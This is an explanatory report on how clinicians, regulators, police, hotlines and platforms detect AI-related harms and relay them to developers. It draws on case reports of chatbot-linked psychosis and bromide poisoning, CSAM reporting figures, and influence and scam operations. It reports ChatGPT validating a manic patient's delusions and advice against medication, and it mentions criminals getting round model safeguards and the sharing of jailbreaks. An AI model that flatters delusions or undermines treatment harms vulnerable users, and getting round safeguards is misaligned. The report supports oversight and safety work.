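Clinicians have to ask patients about chatbots before they can report any harms to a developer. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' undisclosed use of AI (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), this question is not yet a standard part of a first appointment. The review cites a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. The chatbot users were more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so some of them probably had that discussion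 without chatbots coming up.

Asking only whether a patient uses AI for mental health support would not help much, because most such use is presumably harmless. In a 2026 survey of 1,200 psychologists cited by Kahlon and colleagues, 77% had treated patients who used AI this way. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* offers more detailed questions, covering AI use, why the patient uses it, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest asking how far the patient trusts the chatbot and whether heavy use coincides with sleeplessness, intoxication or stress. Kahlon and colleagues describe an approach in which the clinician asks about the benefits before the worries and invites the patient to bring prompts and answers to the next visit.

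Patients may at first be too ill to disclose their chatbot use. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed too much chloride, but the results made little chemical sense, and the doctors and a poison control service worked out that bromide was distorting the measurement. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. He could explain what he had taken only after treatment improved his mental state. He had been trying to remove chloride from his diet, and for three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online, after reading in ChatGPT that bromide could take chloride's place.

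His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, so the immediate cause of his psychosis is much clearer than in Ms A's case. The chatbot's part is less clear because Eichenberger and colleagues had no access to the conversation and could only estimate from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide, with a note that context mattered but no specific health warning. This shows that the model could produce such an answer, but not what the man typed or whether ChatGPT's answer to him was about cleaning products, as the doctors suspected.

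The missing transcript matters more to a developer than the blood test, because with the exact wording its staff could check whether the model had recommended eating bromide or the patient had misread a remark about chemistry. Those two faults need different fixes. The case report gives no date for the first harm or the man's arrival at the hospital. The first known notice to OpenAI came in August 2025, when the journal published the case and a reporter asked the company about it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that a spokesperson pointed to terms stating that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. No later change to the model is known to be connected to the case.

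Doctors can learn far more when a patient gives them the chatbot transcript. A man in his thirties came to a London emergency department after a week of almost no sleep, which followed heavy use of psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. His partner described his long, intense conversations with ChatGPT, and he declined an antipsychotic partly because of the chatbot's advice. He later gave his doctors the transcript, which Shah and Morrin (2026) quote from in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT's reply included "You're not broken. You're expanding". It also told him to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, so a summary based only on the worst lines would be misleading.

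Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode. They add that the man might have told the chatbot to be supportive in a separate chat they did not see, so even a long transcript can leave out the message that explains the rest. They give no calendar dates for the case and do not mention a report to OpenAI or any change the company made. The exchange about medication is still the kind of evidence a developer could test.

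### Which reporting channels cover a chatbot

A hospital that buys an AI tool, such as a scribe that turns a consultation into notes, has a contract with a named supplier and staff who see the output. If the scribe invents a symptom, a doctor can send the faulty note to the supplier, who can raise it with the developer of the underlying model. The hospital has no comparable relationship with the company behind a chatbot that a patient uses at home, and it cannot see the patient's account. Health authorities built their reporting channels around medical products and hospital care, so these channels are poorly suited to reports about chatbots used at home.

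In the United States, reports about faulty medical devices go into MAUDE, a public database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hospitals have ten working days to report a death linked to a device to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. Doctors in private practice and patients may report voluntarily. Software generally counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer disclaims medical use, as OpenAI does in its terms of service, will usually fall outside the reporting duty. Someone could still send the FDA a voluntary report about ChatGPT, but no device manufacturer would have a duty to investigate it. Even when an app is regulated, the manufacturer that receives the report may have built the app on another company's model.

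The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the British equivalent, the Yellow Card scheme. Anyone can use it to report a problem with a medicine or medical device, and NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026) lists software, apps and artificial intelligence among the devices. The threshold is low, since the MHRA's definition of an incident includes an event that almost caused an injury or that affected someone's treatment, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*. A chatbot's advice against an antipsychotic would meet that definition if the chatbot were a medical device. But in its advice on digital mental health tools, the MHRA invites reports about regulated products and says others count as wellbeing or lifestyle products. A general-purpose chatbot would seem to fall outside the scheme unless its developer presents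 it as a medical product. The MHRA can take up reports about regulated devices with the manufacturer.

Few people would think of using the Yellow Card scheme anyway. For *Digital Mental Health Technology*, a report for the MHRA, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) held focus groups with 131 adults and 39 teenagers and interviewed 30 professionals, including doctors, social workers and school staff. Few users had heard of Yellow Card, and no participant, including the professionals, linked it to harm from an app without prompting. Most users said they would not report such harm because they did not know how, expected nothing to come of it or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. If a professional had provided or recommended the tool, however, they would tell that professional. A patient who uses ChatGPT at home without such a recommendation has no obvious person to tell. The MHRA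 has since reworded the Yellow Card website to make clear that it accepts reports on digital mental health tools, according to the MHRA's *Digital mental health technology*.

Hospitals also run internal incident systems, in which staff log falls, drug errors and near misses. Ms A's delusion began outside the hospital, so staff would probably treat it as the reason for her admission, not as an incident. An incident report is more plausible for the London patient, because he refused medication in the emergency department and this affected his care there. Such a report goes to the hospital's own safety team, which would know which supplier to call if the hospital had bought the software. For a chatbot that a patient uses at home, someone would have to decide to contact the developer, and the process doesn't normally require this.

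American hospitals can share incidents with a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many providers and looks for patterns. A 2005 federal law makes the material confidential and largely keeps it out of lawsuits, so that staff can be candid. The law covers patient safety information broadly enough that a hospital could include a case involving a chatbot used at home. But confidentiality also restricts what the organisation can pass on, so a developer is more likely to see a general warning than a case it can look up. ECRI, a nonprofit that runs one of these organisations, named the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare as the top health technology hazard for 2026. Such a warning can reach both hospitals and developers, but it does not identify the conversation or model version behind an injury.

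In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It encourages hospitals to monitor the AI tools they use and to share AI-related safety events confidentially, for example through patient safety organisations. These confidential reports would not go straight to the developer. The guidance focuses on AI that healthcare organisations deploy rather than on chatbots that patients use on their own, such as ChatGPT.

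Clinicians may not report problems even where a channel clearly applies. Pulse reported that when the MHRA urged family doctors in 2025 to report every suspected inaccuracy in clinical AI tools, it searched its Yellow Card database for incidents involving AI scribes and found none. One GP, Dylan Summers, commented under the article that he would not report himself for a mistake he caught in his own first draft, and asked why AI should be different. That is a reasonable question about a single mistake, but a supplier would want to know if its scribe made the same mistake in hundreds of surgeries, and no individual doctor can see that pattern.

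### The case for a public register

None of these channels reliably carries reports about a chatbot a patient uses at home to its developer, so several researchers want a system that would. Olisaeloka and colleagues call for developers to have a duty to report adverse events throughout a product's life, but do not specify who should receive the reports. Chung and colleagues ask for structured safety surveillance. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argued that companies neither watch carefully for chatbot harms nor report them openly, and that nobody was monitoring them systematically. A public register would collect these reports and let outsiders see whether complaints about a model rose after an update.

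Privacy is a serious obstacle to reporting. Danish rules barred Østergaard's group from describing the 38 cases in detail or giving exact numbers for any category with fewer than five patients. Transcripts reveal more than diagnoses because they can contain details such as a dead brother's profession or a patient's career plans. Ms A is recognisable in both a medical journal and a summary of a newspaper article, although neither names her. A register might also count her two or three times. One solution would be to publish only the product, the date and the type of harm, and to send the transcript to the developer with the patient's consent.

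Weak evidence that a chatbot caused the harm is a less convincing reason not to collect reports. Yellow Card has always accepted reports of suspected harm from medicines without requiring proof, because its purpose is to find patterns that deserve investigation. By that standard, the London case would belong in a register even though the case report attributes it to the drugs. Publishing the reports is harder to justify, because readers may mistake the number of reports for a rate of harm, and a popular product will attract more reports than a little-used one even if it is safer.

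Clinicians already under-report drug side effects, and a useful chatbot report takes longer because someone has to obtain the patient's consent and find the relevant passage in what may be hundreds of pages of conversation. Some participants in the focus groups held by Humphreys and colleagues preferred to question users inside the app. The app would display the risks at first use, occasionally prompt users to say whether it was causing problems, and link strongly negative answers to Yellow Card. Such a form could fill in the product and version automatically, but the developer would have to build it, and a person experiencing a delusion may well report no problems.

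### Clinicians who advise developers

OpenAI invites clinicians to advise it through a group it calls its Global Physician Network. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that more than 170 of them reviewed over 1,800 of its models' responses and advised on safer behaviour in conversations about distress. Becker's describes this work alongside the October 2025 update to GPT-5, which was also meant to direct people to professional help. At least for OpenAI, the network partly addresses a complaint made earlier that month in the Psychiatric Times article, that technology companies excluded mental health professionals from training their chatbots.

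The clinicians' judgement goes directly to people who can change the model. But OpenAI decides whom to consult and which responses they see, and the reviewers don't examine the patients. Ms A's conversation included a sensible warning that no machine could replace her brother, and a reviewer shown only that reply might have approved it. The chatbot's encouragement built up over a night when she went without sleep. Her doctors in San Francisco knew about her lack of sleep, the stimulant and her brother, and had read the chat logs. Unless they belonged to the network, they would have had to contact OpenAI from outside, and they published in a journal instead.

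## How police and child-protection hotlines recognise AI in a case

Police can seize phones and compel companies to hand over records, so they have a better chance than other downstream institutions of reading a person's whole conversation with a chatbot. But they use these powers to establish who committed a crime, and they can often do that without learning which AI product the offender used.

### Complaints, devices and company records

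A victim's complaint is usually the fastest source of information but the least reliable on whether AI was used. If a woman pays a caller who sounds like her grandson, she can tell police the time of the call, the number and the account that received the money. Her real grandson can confirm that he didn't call, but she still can't tell whether software or a good mimic produced the voice. Some fakes are easier to spot. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes online job interviews in which the candidate's lips don't match the words, or a cough is heard but not seen.

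A seized phone or laptop can contain prompts, replies, finished images and app receipts. It may also be the only source of this evidence. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of cybercrime, notes that offenders often make AI-generated CSAM on offline models trained with real abuse images, so no company has a log. Police generally need a warrant to search a device and a way past its lock, and getting both can take from days to many months.

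Police can use company records only once they know which company to ask, and they often learn that from the device. In the United States, a subpoena can be enough for basic account details, but police generally need a search warrant for the content of messages. The company's response may include the user's name, login addresses, and dated prompts and replies. The wait depends on the court and the company, and is longer when the request crosses a border. Europol warns that data is often gone by the time investigators ask for it. American police can ask a company to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but under a 30-day deletion policy like the one Anthropic had in 2025, the request could still come too late.

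When the records arrive, investigators may have thousands of messages to read. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced help for police child-safety units, including training and software, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The first tool will help investigators go through long chat logs and companies' answers to legal demands, find possible connections and build timelines, and it will link each finding to its source, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The links matter because a detective needs to check an AI-made summary before relying on it in court. Access depends on the agency's authorisation and on OpenAI's conditions.

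### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, leaving seven people with minor injuries. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army soldier, had shot himself just before the blast. He had no criminal record, and police had not been watching him.

Six days later, Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. They were still examining his laptop, phone and watch, Fortune (2025) reported. His questions covered explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The day before he rented the truck in Denver, he asked how to acquire and use explosive materials, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). It is unclear whether detectives read the questions on one of his devices or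 obtained them from OpenAI.

It is also unclear who first told OpenAI that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT. The company responded to the police announcement by saying that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities, The News International reported. To say this, OpenAI must have seen the conversation or relied on someone's description of it. Detectives or a reporter may have contacted the company, or its staff may have looked up the account after seeing his name in the news.

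The first known harm occurred on 1 January. Police responded that day but did not disclose the ChatGPT link until 7 January. OpenAI probably received its first notice in the same week. No change to the model is known to have followed.

Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of ChatGPT a "game-changer". Police published some of Livelsberger's questions but none of the answers, according to Information Age, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's description. The answers matter because a chatbot can help someone planning an attack even if it supplies only public facts, for example by correcting a mistake or bringing scattered facts together. The experts who spoke to the Review-Journal disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was concerning.

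### Why crime statistics miss AI

Crime statistics generally classify an offence by what the offender did to the victim, so a fraud committed with a cloned voice counts as fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) assigns each complaint a single crime type. It files the "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, under confidence and romance fraud, whether or not the caller used a cloned voice. IC3 records AI only as a "descriptor", an extra label for tracking. The FBI defines this label broadly, applying it when the reported information refers to AI.

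The FBI's 2025 figures are the first to count AI-enabled scams separately, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier year for comparison. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were labelled as AI-related. They accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total, including $632 million from investment fraud. The crime types listed for AI-related complaints add up to only 13,496, so almost 8,900 of these complaints appear under none of the listed types.

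The AI label is much more common on complaints about some crimes than others. It appears on 6% of investment fraud complaints, but on only 0.4% of phishing complaints and about 0.5% (135 of 24,768) of complaints about business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. A fake video of a celebrity recommending shares may well make a victim think of AI, whereas a fluent email from a chatbot looks like any other fluent email. The differences may therefore reflect how easily victims notice AI more than how often criminals use it.

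The count can also be too high, because someone who put money into a non-existent "AI trading bot" would mention AI in the complaint even if the fraudsters used none. The FBI takes the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses, which exceeded $8 billion, as a sign that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most investment fraud involved no AI. The label doesn't identify a product, so a developer can't use the totals to find out how often criminals used its model.

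Europol bases its assessment mainly on intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, its specialists' knowledge and published reports, rather than on complaints. It describes this material as primarily qualitative, so it can describe how criminals use AI but not how often. Fraud networks, for example, use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a human takes over the call, and industry intelligence suggests that criminals often rely on public language models whose safeguards they have bypassed. The developers of those models could search their own logs for these methods, whereas the FBI's totals don't give them specific methods to search for.

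### The path of a CyberTipline report

Child sexual abuse has a more organised reporting system than fraud. In the United States it centres on the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a real child to an image generator and asks for a sexual picture, and the company's filter catches the request.

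Federal law requires American companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. The law does not require companies to search for them, so a developer that does little monitoring may find few cases to report. OpenAI explains in its child-safety figures for the first half of 2025 that a report may contain the illegal content and information about the user and the child. OpenAI can send further reports about the same user later.

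NCMEC's analysts label new images with details such as the child's estimated age, and software recognises files that they have labelled before. NCMEC then makes the report available to police. If the reported user lives in the United States, it can go to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces, police units that specialise in these cases. Most reports go abroad, and 77% of those in 2025 concerned users in other countries. That year the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, and NCMEC marked more than 53,000 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

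A report's usefulness depends on what the company included. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives police enough to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it contains too little, or concerns an image that many people have already reported. In 2025, more than a tenth of company reports lacked the information needed to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC names 12 companies that left this information out of more than half their reports. They include several AI businesses, among them Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI, as well as Lightspeed Systems, whose monitoring software some schools use.

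The company that sent the report may get information back. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance. It also shares hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let software recognise a known file. By the end of 2025, it had given 78 companies access to more than 12.1 million of them. If an image is still online, NCMEC asks the service hosting it to review and remove it. In 2025, removal took 2.6 days on average. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, sends similar notices. Amazon received 676 notifications from these and other hotlines in 2025, confirmed 595 items as CSAM and took an average of 1.22 days to act. This feedback helps a company remove images and write better reports, but it would not show the image generator's developer how to improve the model.

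### What the AI-related total counts

The number of CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC counts any report in which generative AI was connected to the exploitation in some way, including chats and other activity, so the 2025 figure is not a count of AI-made abuse images. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks the total down as follows.

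| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon AI Services reported from its training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in other training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate CSAM | more than 30,000 |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompts included | more than 145,000 |
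| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how it was used | more than 133,000 |

The largest item consists of reports from Amazon, which scanned material from the public web before training its models on it, removed what the scan flagged and reported it to NCMEC. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said the reports contained "very little to almost no information" about where the files came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026). She called them "inactionable" in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon replied that checks of training data could not provide the same detail as tools that scan customers' accounts.

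At that point almost everyone took the images to be genuine. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society relayed a Bloomberg report that every file matched a database of known abuse images of real victims. Amazon's staff then reviewed the files. Of 1,098,047 reports, Amazon confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the rest, a false-positive rate of 99.6%. A loose matching threshold could explain the false positives, because some hashing systems also match images that only look similar. Amazon had told Engadget that its approach to scanning was "deliberately cautious".

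The early reporting correctly said that most of the 2025 total came from one company's training data and gave police little to act on, but it misidentified the files. NCMEC's published total of 1.5 million includes the reports Amazon retracted. Without the Amazon row, the categories in the table add up to roughly 330,000, still about five times the 2024 figure. The most relevant number for developers is probably the 182,000 reports about users who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM.

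Amazon has since given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images and says it improved its detection in 2026. NCMEC also saw reports from Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr improve significantly early that year. Criticism from a hotline can evidently change how a company reports, but it is harder to tell from these figures whether it changes how a model behaves.

Companies seldom identify AI-made images. Since October 2023 the CyberTipline form has had an option to mark a file as AI-generated. By the end of 2025 companies had marked just over 11,000 images and videos this way, while NCMEC staff had categorised more than 158,000 as AI-generated. If police misjudge an image, they might spend days searching for a child who doesn't exist or dismiss an altered photograph of a real one. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-made CSAM, and in many cases the offender was someone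 in the child's life.

The image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 could help police and hotlines recognise AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because it gives a separate signal when CSAM may be AI-generated. Vetted organisations can use it free of charge. In OpenAI's evaluation on images that users had uploaded, it flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, which would leave human reviewers with far fewer innocent images to check. Newsroom America reported that reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. Neither figure measures how often the AI signal is correct, and even a correct signal would not identify which generator made the image.

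### Legal limits on sharing evidence

A detective who finds an illegal image made with a commercial generator can't email it to the developer, because a company isn't permitted to possess CSAM just because it wants to repair its model. In US federal criminal proceedings, the material must stay in the custody of the government or the court. NCMEC may send companies hashes and other identifiers, but not the images.

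A hash is of limited use for fixing an image generator, because it identifies copies of one picture and the same prompt can produce a different picture every time. A developer that keeps hashes of everything its model produces could use a match to recover the prompt, the account and the model version, but only if the hash comes from the original file and the logs still exist. The developer is more likely to still have useful records if it made the report itself, because American law requires it to preserve the report's contents for a year.

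Testing a repair is also legally risky, because an engineer who repeats the offender's prompt to see whether the model still complies may create another illegal image. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks American states to update their child-exploitation laws for AI in a way that also encourages responsible companies to do safety work. Until local law clearly permits such testing, engineers can test a prompt filter without running the generator, but they learn less about the generator that way.

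Chat logs without illegal images are easier to share, but an open investigation still restricts what police can disclose. A detective may worry about alerting other suspects, prejudicing a trial or exposing a victim, and American grand jury proceedings have their own secrecy rules. A warrant usually identifies an account and a time period, so the developer could use it to find the conversation. But police don't have to explain in the warrant what the model did wrong, and the legal staff who answer it may never discuss it with the people who train the model.

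### What a closed case can teach a developer

Many of these restrictions ease once a case is over, but no stage of an ordinary prosecution involves telling the developer what happened. The case file may also lack the details a developer would need. To convict someone of possessing AI-made CSAM, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly had the images, but they often don't need to establish which model and version produced them.

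Some cases may give developers no reason to change the model. Livelsberger's question about fireworks in Arizona is one that thousands of innocent people might ask, and refusing it would inconvenience them without stopping anyone who can use a search engine. The sequence of his questions was more revealing than any one of them, so the case may be more useful for improving how a developer monitors accounts. Similarly, the boys at Lancaster Country Day School opened new email accounts to get round an app's waiting period. The app's operator could respond by linking accounts that upload photographs of the same person, without changing the image model.

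Other cases contain evidence that a developer can use to find and fix a vulnerability, such as the wording a fraudster used to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Europol describes online communities where people who make AI-generated CSAM exchange ready-made prompts. In one operation, which followed an arrest in Denmark in 2024, investigators identified 273 suspects connected with a subscription service for such images and made 25 arrests. Developers can't stop offenders from running open-weight models on their own computers, but the prompts these offenders trade might also work on a commercial generator. If police seized such prompts, they could remove personal details and pass on the text where the law allows, and the generator's developer could test its prompt filter on the text without generating any images.

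## How platforms and companies that build on AI models pass on warnings

Social platforms often see AI-enabled abuse early, because people who make fake nudes, scam messages or propaganda articles need an audience. Like the police, though, platforms can usually close a case without learning which model produced the material, for example by deleting a fraudulent investment advert and banning the advertiser.

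### What platforms can detect

User reports can reveal kinds of abuse that software cannot yet recognise, but they arrive only after someone has seen the post, and that person rarely knows what made it. Classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a post is, for example, sexual or fraudulent, can catch material before anyone complains. A nudity classifier will flag a nude image whether it came from a camera or a generator. Hash matching, which checks files against a list of known ones, misses a freshly generated image because nobody has added it to the list yet.

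Platforms also look for suspicious account behaviour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Facebook Page called "Kenya Watchtower" that posed as a news outlet but had started out as "Farmtown5". Related Pages had managers in Russia and Ukraine. These signs don't show whether the operators used an AI model, or which one, because they would be just as suspicious if a person had typed every post.

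Provenance labels are meant to show where a file came from. Some generators attach a signed record, under a standard called Content Credentials, that can name the tool that made the file. Others hide a watermark in the image, as Google does with SynthID. Screenshots don't include the signed record, and many platforms strip it from uploads. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial. A test of one video can't show how often the record survives, but it suggests that the evidence often disappears at the first upload. A watermark survives copying better, but the platform needs the right detector, and people who run an open-weight model themselves can often switch the watermark off.

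Text posts usually carry no label. The best evidence of which model wrote one is then an exact match with an answer in the developer's logs, which the platform cannot see. OpenAI found such matches while investigating a campaign in support of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Someone had run one article through ChatGPT the day before it was published on 27 October 2025. Another article was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, except that someone had removed the em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. A platform that wants to know which model wrote a post therefore has to ask developers and guess which one to ask first.

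### Lantern

The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023 to give child-protection teams at different companies a standing way to warn one another. A company that finds child sexual exploitation on its own service can send others a "signal", such as a web address, a hash or an account name. The recipient treats the signal as a lead and must investigate and find a breach of its own rules before it acts.

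In one case, police asked Meta about a man who was sharing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) he had produced. Meta investigated, reported the case to the American hotline NCMEC and put signals into Lantern. The payments company Block used these signals to find 18 Cash App accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM, and Microsoft found several Xbox accounts. Block would have struggled to recognise the payments without Meta's information because they look like any other small transfers.

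According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies belonged to the Lantern programme at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. Members sign a legal agreement and complete yearly training. They shared 983,602 signals in 2025: 574,702 web addresses, 369,230 hashes, 32,729 keywords and AI prompts, and 6,941 pieces of account information. Only 15 of the 31 companies contributed signals, up from eight in 2024.

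Members acted on about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern, compared with 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, even though the number of signals grew. They also acted on far fewer web addresses, while removing more than twice as many images and other files. The Tech Coalition warns against reading much into such changes, because members report results voluntarily and are still changing how they count them. But it acknowledges that members are sharing less account information and that some signals arrive too late to be useful.

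Lantern is open only to companies, so a school or hotline can't submit a signal. It covers only the sexual exploitation of children, so a fake nude of an adult teacher or a chatbot's advice to fast would fall outside it. When the main offender is a child, as in many school deepfake cases, members are expected to take extra precautions and may send the information only to the company directly concerned.

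Members shared 5,641 signals about AI-related material in 2025, up from 327 the year before but only 0.6% of the total. Every one was a web address supplied by a social media company, and the most common kind was a link to a nudify app. An app store can use such a link to remove the app, and a social platform can use it to block the app's adverts. But the link doesn't identify the model behind the app, and the Tech Coalition's figures for AI-related signals include no prompts that a developer could test. The coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI products during 2026 and to set up a working group for them.

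### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers have their own exchange, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. The Forum's executive director told a subcommittee hearing in June 2026 that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement they signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

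The agreement is clearly useful in some of the cases that downstream institutions see. If police passed a fraudster's jailbreak to one member and that member shared it, the other five could test it the same day. The agreement is less suited to a fake nude made by an app with no safeguards, or to a conversation like Ms A's, in which ChatGPT encouraged a delusion without any jailbreak.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the exchange works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It gives neither the number of warnings nor an example of a fix. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a collection of working jailbreaks would help people who want to use them, but a yearly count of warnings would reveal little.

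The Frontier Model Forum's founding mandate also covers sharing with governments and other stakeholders. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so xAI could join before a social platform such as Snapchat. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a developer might also brief a government agency about an emerging threat. These briefings are voluntary and can be informal, and the developer and the agency decide together what is useful to share.

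### Tips between platforms and developers

Many of the publicly known warnings went directly from one company's investigators to another's. Companies choose what to pass on, and these exchanges have no membership list or published count. The main public record of such tips is OpenAI's threat reports, which describe groups of accounts the company has banned.

A developer can also find a campaign without a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, credits no outside tip and describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel. Readers on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram saw posts in English and German. In its logs, OpenAI could see that the users prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue to their origin. It could also link accounts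 that a platform might have treated as unrelated. One user made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

But the logs covered only the promotional side of the campaign. OpenAI's models had not written the institute's articles. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of them and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Anyone with a search engine could have discovered this without the prompts, which only OpenAI could see.

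OpenAI began investigating the "Kenya Watchtower" case after a lead from Meta, which banned the Facebook Pages involved. The Pages posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola, and the largest had about 3,000 followers. OpenAI found the instructions behind the posts in its logs. The ChatGPT user pasted in edits and feedback in Russian and attributed them to a manager. The user said that one article, which called for Angola's president to receive the Nobel Peace Prize, was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Other articles appeared on African news websites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who does not seem to exist.

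In the logs, the user also asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini and uploaded a picture that Gemini had apparently made. Google might therefore have held logs of the same operation, but OpenAI does not mention telling Google about it. A platform's tip to one developer can easily fail to reach the other developers whose models the operators use.

A lead from WhatsApp, which Meta owns, led OpenAI to a scam network that probably operated around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network's members posed as lovers, investment experts and police officers, and used ChatGPT to translate their messages and forge documents. They also used it for office work, and those logs included records of workers' debts, fines and visa overstays. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape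 attempts. The people sending the scam messages may therefore have been victims of trafficking, which recipients could not have known to report to WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities.

A platform can also learn from shared information how criminals respond to its decisions. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that WhatsApp banned fake investment groups run by another network, probably also in Cambodia, and that the scammers then used ChatGPT to write messages blaming the bans on false reports by a competitor. OpenAI and Meta each supplied information that led to further investigation and bans. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had reported a joint operation that August, in which the two companies disrupted a Cambodian scam centre whose schemes moved between Meta's apps, TikTok and Telegram.

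OpenAI knows much less about the victims. It relies mostly on what the scammers type, and it could not confirm how much money they claimed to have taken. Victims can report their losses, but one network seems to have planned for that. Its members posed as lawyers who recover stolen money, and OpenAI found a link between them and a copy of the website of IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Anyone who clicked "file a complaint" on the copy reached a Telegram account impersonating IC3.

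Two companies can also act on the same accounts without either being credited with tipping off the other. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that X appears to have suspended independently of OpenAI's investigation. That is reassuring about X's detection, though the two teams may have duplicated work.

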